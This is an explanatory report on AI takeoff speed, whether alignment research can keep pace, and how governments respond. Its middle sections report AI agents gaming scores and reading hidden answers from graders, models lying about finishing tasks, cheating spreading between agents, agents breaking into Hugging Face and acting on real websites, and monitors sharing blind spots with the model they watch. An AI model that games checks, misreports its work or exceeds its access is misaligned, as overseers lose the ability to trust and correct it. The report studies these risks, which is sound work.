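In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the numerical predictions *AI 2027* made for 2025 with what happened and found that progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised their estimate to about 75% in July, and by August their estimates ranged from 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them.

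The errors went in both directions. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score was only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue grew to about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. As the scenario predicted, AI assistants that could order food or fill in spreadsheets appeared in 2025 and struggled to attract regular users.

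Most other forecasters expected slower progress than happened. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts against progress over the previous 18 months. The public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months took between six and 18 months.

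Mathematics produced the largest errors. In December 2024, over a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. AI settled one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He had also forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard problems with known answers, by the end of 2026. His forecast was more optimistic than most of his panel's, but AI reached 94% by September.

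This record is a good reason to distrust forecasts of late dates for AI abilities that a computer can test, but less reason to dismiss Erdil's median forecast of 2040 for full automation. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now.

Nobody has a record of predicting how long takeoff lasts, because no takeoff has finished. The closest thing to a test is how much AI speeds up its own development. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo judged reality to be behind the *AI 2027* scenario on this measure, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. In November, relying on METR, the project judged reality to be five months ahead.

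## Whether alignment research can keep pace

Alignment researchers learn mostly from AI systems that already exist, and a fast takeoff could leave them too little time to learn from each one. The worry has four premises:

1. Developers improve alignment mainly by finding failures and fixing them.
2. This takes time, and developers have to finish before the next generation of AI arrives.
3. A fast takeoff removes that time.
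4. Some failures appear only in systems too capable for people to correct.

The first premise is true of most present work. Some researchers look for theoretical guarantees that would hold before anyone builds the system, but nobody has found one that covers today's language models. The second was true of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, because investigators needed about a month to work out what had happened. It is less true of failures that a computer can measure, because AI can now correct some of those within days. The third depends on how much of the alignment work speeds up along with everything else, and the fourth is the most disputed.

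### Relative speed and fixed delays

If AI speeds up alignment research as much as capabilities research, a faster takeoff doesn't leave alignment further behind. Suppose that at today's pace alignment needs ten years of work, and AI will become dangerously capable in six years. Researchers will finish 60% of the work in time. If AI makes both kinds of research four times as fast, dangerous AI arrives in a year and a half, but researchers do six years' worth of alignment work in that time, so they still finish 60%.

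The result changes if the two kinds of research speed up by different amounts, or if part of the work can't go any faster.

| Case | Time until dangerous AI | Time alignment needs | Share of that time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| No speed-up | 6 years | 10 years | 60% |
| Both four times as fast | 1.5 years | 2.5 years | 60% |
| Capability four times as fast, alignment twice | 1.5 years | 5 years | 30% |
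| Both four times as fast, except for three years of alignment work | 1.5 years | 4.75 years | 32% |
| The same, except that two years of capability work are also fixed | 3 years | 4.75 years | 63% |

If three of the ten years can't be shortened, alignment research takes those three years plus a quarter of the other seven. Extra AI labour can't finish it in time, because the three fixed years alone are twice the time available. Fixed delays in capability research, by contrast, give alignment research more time.

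Capability researchers have to wait for training runs and new chips, but alignment research has delays too. Finding out whether a model still behaves well after a year of use takes a year, and a good safety method doesn't protect people until every company able to build dangerous AI adopts it. Scientists can also be slow to accept a correct idea; geologists, for example, took about half a century to accept continental drift.

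The example also assumes a known amount of alignment work, but nobody knows how much is needed. The first 60% might remove most of the danger, or the danger might remain until the last step is done.

### Learning from early failures

A slow takeoff might help by bringing many more people into alignment research. Shlegeris (2022), in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*, argues that in a fast takeoff the danger of an AI takeover never looks much more obvious than it did in 2022, so the people who already worry about it have to do most of the research. In a slow takeoff, ordinary companies meet versions of the same problems in products that aren't dangerous, and have their own engineers work on them. Safety researchers should then try to predict which problems the companies will neglect.

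One of Shlegeris's examples is using AI to help people judge another AI's answers. Researchers had proposed this as an alignment plan, but Shlegeris came to think that companies would obviously do the simple versions anyway.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that companies would train their systems to conceal problems. When developers train a model on people's ratings, they reward answers that look good, even if those answers have faults the raters miss. Companies then fix the faults that customers see and complain about, so the most successful products end up being the ones with hidden faults. Shlegeris replied that people do notice slight misalignment in things they use a lot, such as a Facebook news feed that pursues clicks. Wentworth answered that Facebook changed the feed's metric once users complained, which did nothing about any harm that users hadn't noticed or hadn't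 traced to the feed.

Researchers may learn little from even a visible failure if the fix applies only to that failure. Engineers could patch a thousand separate mistakes in a self-driving car without learning anything that applies to a superintelligence.

Ordinary users now encounter alignment failures. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving. About 43% involve overeagerness, 17% a destructive action and 6% reward hacking, which means satisfying the measure of success without doing the task. The project rates 79% of the incidents as negligible or minor and 3.4% as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and an AI model sorted them. They fit Shlegeris's prediction that failures would show up early in ordinary products, but they can't settle the dispute with Wentworth because people report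 only the faults they notice.

Controlled tests are more informative about how often agents cheat. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, tested 20 models in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks and recorded the share of runs in which the agent cheated. The table gives some of the results, including several reported in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

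| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Both of Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 models in the table cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. This is encouraging because it suggests that developers can reduce a failure they can measure, although the models may also differ in size and purpose. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private to keep them out of training data, but its tracker counts only the cheating that Gray Swan detects. Wentworth's worry therefore applies here on a small scale, since a model that cheats in ways the testers miss would get the same low score as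 an honest one.

Even a low rate of cheating can matter when AIs do research at a large scale. If AI researchers completed a million tasks a day and cheated on 0.8% of them, they would produce 8,000 bad results a day.

### Methods that might stop working

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think even many years of practice on weaker systems could be misleading. They expect methods that work on those systems to fail on more capable ones.

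In 2022 Soares described a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI's abilities begin to carry over to many new kinds of problem but its good behaviour doesn't. Bad plans fail and false beliefs lead to wrong predictions, so an AI's errors of ability get corrected. A bad goal isn't corrected in the same way, because an AI can pursue it very competently. Soares compares this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who had desires, such as the desire for sex, that led to many descendants in the conditions of the time. When people became clever enough to invent contraception, they could satisfy that desire without having children.

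Yudkowsky argues that no safe test can fully reproduce a dangerous situation. An AI that behaves well while it can't overpower its operators may not continue to do so once it can. If developers discover this only when the AI can resist correction, they won't get another attempt.

Christiano agrees that people have to succeed the first time a failure would be irreversible, but he thinks they can learn from earlier failures. For instance, researchers can train a weak model to deceive and then test which methods detect the deception. Evolution is also an imperfect comparison for AI training. AI developers can at least try to examine a model's motives, test those motives in invented situations and retrain the model when something looks wrong, none of which was possible in natural selection.

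Another reply is that each generation of AI could check a successor only slightly more capable than itself, so people wouldn't have to go straight from supervising today's models to supervising a superintelligence. As AI did more work that was hard for people to check, it would also put more labour into checking it. An AI that people could trust with year-long research projects would mostly go on to do other projects of about that length, so its circumstances wouldn't change completely.

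This reply works only if progress is gradual, because a sudden jump in ability would leave the checkers far behind the system they were checking. The first AI in the chain must also be trustworthy. If it were only pretending to be aligned, its extra labour would make the problem worse. The dispute is therefore partly about whether early human-level AI would secretly pursue its own goals, and people can't settle that just by observing its behaviour when it knows it is being watched.

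### Why alignment research is hard to delegate

Alignment research has a better chance of keeping up if AI does the research. Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, argued in 2025 that developers should try extremely hard to build AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building such a researcher should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if people could build the superintelligence by themselves, they could build the researcher first and have it help with the rest. They might also be able to build the researcher even if they couldn't build an aligned superintelligence without help.

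Carlsmith thinks the most frightening scenarios are those where AI massively accelerates capability research while safety work still depends on a limited supply of people working at human speed. Those people wouldn't have enough time unless safety turned out to need very little work.

Carlsmith examines evaluation more closely than any other obstacle. Developers can train AI for a task, or improve it by trial and error, only if they can tell good work from bad. This is easy when the aim is to raise a test score, and harder but usually manageable in ordinary experimental science. It is hardest for conceptual questions, such as whether passing an honesty test would be evidence that a superintelligence is honest, which people can judge only by thinking about them. Alignment researchers already disagree about which existing work is good.

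Readers also judge research partly by who produced it. A reader who knows that a colleague is trying to find the truth can trust the colleague's paper a little further than its contents alone would justify. Nobody has comparable evidence about an AI. Carlsmith would therefore automate experimental alignment research first, then use it to develop better ways of evaluating conceptual research.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute are less optimistic. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, they argue that the plan could end in disaster even if no AI tries to sabotage it. They consider a programme in which each generation of AI helps people estimate the probability that the next one is safe, and developers deploy the next one if that probability is high enough. Developers could then deploy an unsafe AI because everyone was convinced by a wrong estimate.

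Part of the difficulty is that researchers can't release a possibly dangerous system to see whether it does any harm. They have to measure something else, such as its behaviour in staged tests, and judge how much this reveals. They also have to combine results that may share a fault. Suppose ten tests each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous goal. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. If all ten depend on the same mistaken assumption, the chance could be as high as 20%. An overall estimate that wrongly assumes independence could therefore be too low by a factor of about two million, even if the 20% figure for each test is accurate.

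People make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's mistakes to be harder to catch. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Copies of the same model share training data and habits, so agreement among a thousand copies is much weaker evidence than agreement among a thousand people. Reviewers also won't think to look for some errors. An AI doing research might, for example, give a file a name that reveals a test's purpose to the model being tested.

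Current models already misreport work that goes badly. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests with impossible programming tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 lied about finishing in 29% of samples. Reviewers can catch most such errors today, but they will be less likely to as the research gets harder.

Most sciences recover from bad judgement because later work exposes it. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether. Experiments and the theory of relativity eventually changed their minds, and the delay did little harm. In alignment research, a wrong safety estimate might lead developers to release a misaligned system before anyone found the error.

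Bowkis and colleagues see two possible remedies. Developers could train AI on research that people can check, and rely on the AI's good judgement carrying over to research they can't. Or they could break a difficult judgement into smaller parts that people can check, although this doesn't yet solve the problem of combining results that share a fault.

Capability researchers have less of this difficulty, because they can usually train a model, test it and see whether its score went up. This is a good reason to expect AI to speed up capability research more than alignment research, as in the example where only 30% of the work is done in time. Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that evaluation problems also hinder other valuable uses of AI, which gives companies a commercial reason to solve them. But companies might not solve them until late in an intelligence explosion, when much of the time for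 alignment research would already be gone.

### What automated alignment researchers have done

The best-known test of AI as an alignment researcher is *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), which Anthropic published in April 2026. It uses a problem that resembles people supervising AI more intelligent than themselves. A weak model labels a set of examples, sometimes wrongly, and a strong model learns from those labels. The AI acting as researcher must find a training method that makes the strong model better than the weak one.

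The score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves. It is 0 if the strong model does no better than the weak one, and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels. Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and correct labels would bring the strong model to 80%. A method that brings it to 75% gains 15 of the possible 20 percentage points, so it scores 0.75.

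Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. They proposed ideas, ran experiments, and shared their findings and code. The agents worked 800 hours in total, compared with about 112 for two people working eight-hour days. But they cost only about $22 an hour each, so a company could afford many more of them.

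The agents had developed their methods on examples of which chatbot replies people prefer, and the methods did not always work on other tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, while the second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the strong model worse at programming. Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the system that trains Anthropic's products. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. That method had scored 0.78 in the original experiment, so the trial does not show whether the method that scored 0.97 would have done better.

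The agents also gamed the score. On mathematics, one found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and had the strong model choose it without using the weak teacher. On programming, agents were supposed to predict whether code was correct, but they ran it instead. Others obtained some of the hidden answers from the scoring system. These tricks raised the score but were useless for the problem of supervising an AI when nobody knows the right answers. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught, but they had not predicted any of these tricks, although they had tried to make the tests resistant to gaming.

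The agents did much worse when they began without separate research directions, because they soon settled on a few similar ideas. This is some evidence that copies of one model share blind spots. Anthropic also acknowledges that it picked a problem unusually well suited to automation, with one objective score. Still, a general solution would be a large step, because people could use it to train AI on research that they can't fully evaluate themselves.

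*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 follow-up by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, tested agents on tasks closer to everyday alignment work. The agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, had to correct ten known failures in small models, including deception, flattery and breaches of privacy. They read earlier research, wrote a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score, then repeated this for up to 48 hours.

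According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, depending on the failure. The best methods also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while proposals from six experienced researchers closed 20% on average. But the best human proposal came much closer to the agents' score, and the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing the results. The agents' score is also the best of about 150 attempts, so it includes some luck.

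Chen and colleagues then started 30 new runs from a human researcher's idea. These did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. People may now help more with failures like these by designing good tests than by suggesting fixes.

A separate trial bears on whether one generation of AI can align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on aligning an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. The best method used just over 2,000 training examples.

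This is real progress on the second premise, since AI can find fixes for many measurable failures in days. It is much weaker evidence about the fourth, because nobody has a test for a failure that will first appear in a far more capable system. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which reports the August experiments, warns that the results may not carry over to open-ended, hard-to-supervise research. The experiments also didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training, which developers would need to know before relying on them.

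### Errors that pass from one AI to another

Automated researchers work faster when they share results, but they may also copy one another's bad habits. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. In one experiment, agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would count. A third of them cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to look at. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated.

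Even after an AI reviewer rejected the cheat, 34% of the agents still cheated. Cheating also carried over to new tasks. Of the agents that had earlier seen a successful cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem with no shared work to copy, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

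The agents in the April and August experiments shared their work in much the same way. The August team did look for cheating, and its monitor found attempts in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts (2.4%). The monitor and the agents were copies of the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, so they could have shared blind spots. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because this model still tends to reveal its intentions in its written reasoning. Future models might not, and Chan and colleagues note that recent generations have become harder to oversee.

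Cheating for a higher score is different from scheming, in which an AI pursues a hidden goal. A scheming researcher might sabotage alignment work or withhold its best ideas. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of their successors, passing on their faults. The AIs in these experiments seem to have cheated only to get work accepted or raise its score. But InternetUA mentions an August study by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways, so developers can't assume that the two problems are unrelated.

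If each generation of AI builds the next, errors can enter at every step. If each generation has a 95% chance of producing an aligned successor, and alignment never returns once it is lost, the chance that ten generations in a row are aligned is about 60%. At 99% per generation, it is about 90%. These estimates are too pessimistic if more capable successors find and repair earlier mistakes, and too optimistic if each generation is harder to check than the last. People might have years to look for errors between the first generation and the tenth in a slow takeoff, but only months in a fast one, where most of the checking would be done by AI that earlier generations had built.

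Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align the Superhuman AI Researcher they expect in 2027. They believe using a misaligned system to build its successors would put people in an extremely bad position.

Carlsmith points out that a company could also fail after building trustworthy AI researchers, by giving them too little time, staff or compute. Such decisions partly determine how fast alignment research moves relative to capability research, since the same chips can run AI researchers working on either. Outsiders know little about how companies divide their chips between the two, and Anthropic cancelled the check METR had planned.

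## How quickly society and governments can respond

Powerful AI would strain laws and institutions even if every system were aligned, because people could still use it to attack others, seize power or replace millions of workers. Laws tend to lag behind technology, which legal scholars call the pacing problem. Legislators have to notice a change, agree on a rule and give people time to comply, and the technology keeps changing in the meantime.

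Legislating earlier is hard for a different reason, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't yet tell what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. The period when the harm is visible and the technology is still easy to change might last several years in a slow takeoff, but only weeks in a fast one.

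### A century in ten years

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that advanced AI is likely to bring a century of technological development in less than a decade. To illustrate that speed, it imagines the century from 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. In this scenario, people walk on the Moon in mid-1929, and the United States bombs Hiroshima three months after starting the Manhattan Project. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and "filled with far more risks".

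People can't think, talk or learn ten times as fast, so the same history wouldn't simply happen faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest a second version, in which technology develops at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Fixed schedules would cause trouble early. The US Food and Drug Administration must announce advisory committee meetings at least 15 days ahead, and its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results came out. At ten times the normal pace, most of a year's progress would happen in that month.

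By the same reasoning, the first institutions to fail would probably be those that act through a series of steps that each take a minimum amount of time. Legislatures meet in sessions and put bills through several readings. Courts usually rule only after someone has suffered harm and sued, and appeals can add years. Voters who choose a government every four years would see forty years of technological change between elections.

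Presidents, military commanders and company boards can decide within hours, so they would keep functioning longer than slower institutions and would probably gain power as those institutions fell behind. Chan and colleagues warn that checks on power work only while nobody can vastly out-think and out-execute everyone else.

AI could speed up some official work, such as drafting rules and analysing evidence. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI advisers to help significantly, but think that human brains and institutional schedules would still limit good decisions. Some delays also have a purpose. A notice period gives people time to read a proposal and object to it, a protection they would lose if the government cut the period from 15 days to one.

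### How long laws have taken

The European Union's AI Act shows how long a major law can take. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the European Commission proposed the law in 2021. The Parliament and the member states added a chapter on general-purpose models, which include the large language models behind ChatGPT, during negotiations. The EU published the final law in July 2024, but the law's requirements take effect in stages.

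Companies were supposed to comply with the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed an amendment (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026), and the final text postponed the deadline to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. The amendment was published on 24 July 2026, nine days before the original deadline (Garrigues, *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, 2026). The delay gives a committee time to write the technical standards that tell companies how to comply (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act*, 2026).

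Legislators had finished their part, and the delay came from a slower body. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who criticizes the Act as too demanding, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says the EU has only gained time. But the postponement applies to particular uses of AI, and the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, so the delay is weaker evidence about governments' ability to control the most powerful systems than it first appears.

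American states have moved faster. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York enacted the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that requires yearly independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require such audits.

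International agreement is even slower. In November 2026, after 13 years of talks, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to draft a text, and governments haven't decided whether it will be legally binding.

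The table compares these periods with the technological change that would fit into them if progress were ten times as fast.

| Process | Time taken | Progress in that time, at today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of a US drug advisory meeting | 15 days | 5 months |
| SB 53, from enactment to effect | 3 months | 2.5 years |
| The EU's postponement of its own deadlines | 8 months | 7 years |
| RAISE Act, from enactment to effect | 1 year | 10 years |
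| Illinois law, from enactment to first audits | 1.5 years | 15 years |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to full effect | 7 years | 70 years |
| UN talks, up to the decision to draft rules | 13 years | 130 years |

Companies already release models much more often than governments pass laws. Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). At that rate, one company would release about 40 models between the signing of the Illinois law and the first audits.

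This comparison makes the law look slower than it is, because legislators don't have to pass a new law for every model. Under the RAISE Act, developers will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, whichever model is involved. SB 53 allows 15 days. Even if AI progress were ten times as fast, 72 hours would bring only about a month of progress at the current pace. Such general duties reduce the pacing problem considerably, but they cover only what legislators foresaw. Closing the gaps in reporting on companies' internal use of AI, for instance, would require new legislation.

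### The argument that adoption sets the pace

People who expect society to have enough time often argue that technologies take much longer to spread into everyday use (diffusion) than to invent. The best-known version of this argument is in *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades.

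Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process into four stages, each with its own obstacles. Researchers develop a new ability, companies turn it into products, individuals start to use them, and finally organisations and laws change to suit them. A model that passes the bar exam is not yet a product that lawyers can rely on, because legal work differs from answering exam questions. Developers of self-driving cars needed decades, partly because they had to learn from real driving. Factory owners had to reorganise their buildings and their work before they got much benefit from electric motors. Better AI removes few of these obstacles, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the major economic and social effects to take decades. They also think governments should worry less about how fast abilities improve, because AI does good or harm only when someone deploys it, and people can intervene at many points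 before and during deployment.

Early figures on use support them. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, cite an estimate that about 40% of American adults used generative AI but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If AI saved a quarter of the time in those hours, labour productivity would rise by less than one percentage point. People also don't always use the tools they have access to. In September 2025, their newsletter of the same name reported that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used its reasoning models on any given day, almost a year after OpenAI introduced them. People use AI far more now, but its effects on total output and employment have stayed small, much as the argument predicts.

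The main objection is that an intelligence explosion could happen inside AI companies before most people had adopted even the AI that started it. AI companies are the first to use their own models, their staff understand them, and they need no regulator's permission to use them. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits to over 80% between January 2025 and May 2026. Diffusion can be very fast when there are few obstacles, and fast diffusion matters most for takeoff in AI research.

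Narayanan and Kapoor reply that self-improvement won't lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the system. An AI can't get new data from the physical world, or legal permission to run a hospital, by improving its own design. They also wrote in 2025 that AI researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. That judgement has held up poorly, given the AI-driven acceleration METR found at Anthropic. They acknowledged at the time that if recursive self-improvement were achieved, their whole thesis would be more likely to be wrong.

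Another critic, oliviahelens, accepts in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. Gradual early effects are compatible with both views, because early employment figures would look much the same whether a technology will take forty years to spread or is about to accelerate inside a few companies.

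The argument is strongest for effects that require millions of people to change how they work, such as mass unemployment, and much weaker for what a single company, army or criminal group could do alone. Kapoor and Narayanan accept part of this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), noting that an attacker can skip the slow process of organisational adoption. Slow diffusion puts defenders at a disadvantage. A hospital may take years to adopt new security software, while a hacker can use a new model on the day it appears.

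### Preparing before a capability spreads

Governments can try to control which AI systems exist and who has them, or they can help society cope with the systems that do exist. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls the second approach adaptation, and defines it as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability without changing the capability or how widely it has spread.

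One example is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into revealing passwords. The company can make the attack harder to attempt by keeping staff contact details private, and less likely to succeed by training staff and limiting who can open sensitive files. It can also reduce the damage from a successful attack, such as by keeping false documents on its computers so that a thief doesn't know which are real. Adaptation usually takes deliberate effort, though some happens by itself. British pedestrians are safer than they used to be partly because of speed limits and road safety campaigns, as well as their own caution.

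Bernardi and colleagues think adaptation will become more important because a given level of AI ability keeps getting cheaper to develop. The computing used to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3.

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner develops this point in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. A government can keep track of the most advanced models at any given time, because training them takes enormous computing clusters. But to keep terrorists from ever having AI of a certain ability, it has to watch more and more people as that ability gets cheaper. Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year, until anyone with a large enough plot of land came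 under suspicion because of the traces of uranium in its soil.

Toner calls the time between the first appearance of a dangerous ability and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. She recommends using it to prepare for what attackers will soon be able to do. People can lengthen the buffer by delaying the public release of dangerous models or by forecasting the danger earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) gives an idea of the buffer's current length in cybersecurity. Anyone can download and run open-weight models, so developers can't withdraw them or reliably enforce safeguards.

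A fast takeoff could shorten or lengthen the buffer. If every developer's progress became ten times as fast, a six-month gap would close in about 18 days. If only the leading companies sped up, the developers of open models would fall further behind, and the public would have longer to prepare for each new ability. But the leading companies would then have great power over everyone else, and the extra time would help only if outsiders knew what the unreleased models could do.

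Toner doubts that buffers would be enough if AI advanced very quickly. The same officials might have to deal with several new threats within a few years, along with economic disruption and international conflict. Society has long dealt with criminals who get better tools, but she is less hopeful that it could adapt to AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience with machines more capable than themselves.

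### Why some defences keep up better than others

Defenders do best when they can produce and distribute a defence about as fast as attackers can produce an attack. This is often possible in software. If AI finds a flaw in a web browser and writes a fix within an hour, the developer can send it to millions of computers that day.

Kapoor and Narayanan point out that programs called fuzzers have been finding software flaws at a superhuman scale for years. Anyone could download them, including criminals, yet they became mainly defensive tools because defenders had better access to the systems they were testing and paid for much of the development. Earlier transitions were rougher. When malicious programs first spread across the internet, teenagers could bring down large shopping websites.

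Even in software, a defence works only once people install it. Schools, hospitals, power grid operators and small government agencies often lack the staff to update their systems promptly, and some can't switch off essential equipment to do so. AI could cut the time it takes to write a fix from weeks to minutes, but these organisations could still take just as long to install it.

Vaccines depend even more on slow physical work. Suppose that designing a vaccine takes two months, and that testing, manufacturing and administering it take another ten. If AI cuts the design time to a day, people get protection after about ten months instead of twelve. An outbreak that doubles every month would grow roughly 1,000-fold before then, instead of 4,000-fold. This would save many lives, but the outbreak would still be enormous. Chan and colleagues add that the danger is greater if AI able to help with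 biological weapons arrives before developers have good safeguards against misuse.

Biological attackers also depend on physical work. They need materials, specialised equipment and practical skills that are hard to learn from instructions. Governments can make that work harder now, for example by requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. They can also prepare for diseases that nobody has identified yet. Toner suggests stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks and building factories that can quickly expand vaccine production. These measures get some of the slow work done before an attack.

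The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts to make society more resilient to AI as uneven and largely untested.

### Whether warnings lead to action

Preparation has to begin before the worst harm happens, so a lot depends on whether people act on warnings, and there were many in 2026. *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, though most had no known harmful effects. Later in September, OpenAI's chief scientist, a co-founder of Anthropic and the Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton were among those who warned in the paper by Chan and colleagues that governments were not sufficiently prepared.

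Companies can react quickly once they notice a problem, but noticing it can take longer. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations in October, after finding that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites. One of those actions had gone undetected for about two months.

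Governments changed what they said about AI faster than they changed their laws. On 14 September, President Donald Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a hoax (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Less than three weeks later, he announced an AI task force (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). But in November he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

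Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called that month for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). In the United States, the Democrats won both houses of Congress. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), strong AI legislation has become much more likely, although it would still need Trump's signature.

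These events suggest that officials can change their position within weeks, but not that the incidents caused the change. An election was approaching, and voters had other concerns about AI, including jobs and electricity bills. The binding measures of 2026 also went in different directions. Illinois passed its audit law in the same month that the EU's postponement took effect.

Kapoor and Narayanan blame much of the federal government's inaction on its own procedures. They had seen no concrete federal action on transparency rules, audits or legal protection for safety researchers, even though people who disagree about AI's dangers often support these measures. Protecting thousands of hospitals and power companies requires new funding and cooperation among many agencies, and many people can block the effort. A president can much more easily restrict a few AI companies by executive order.

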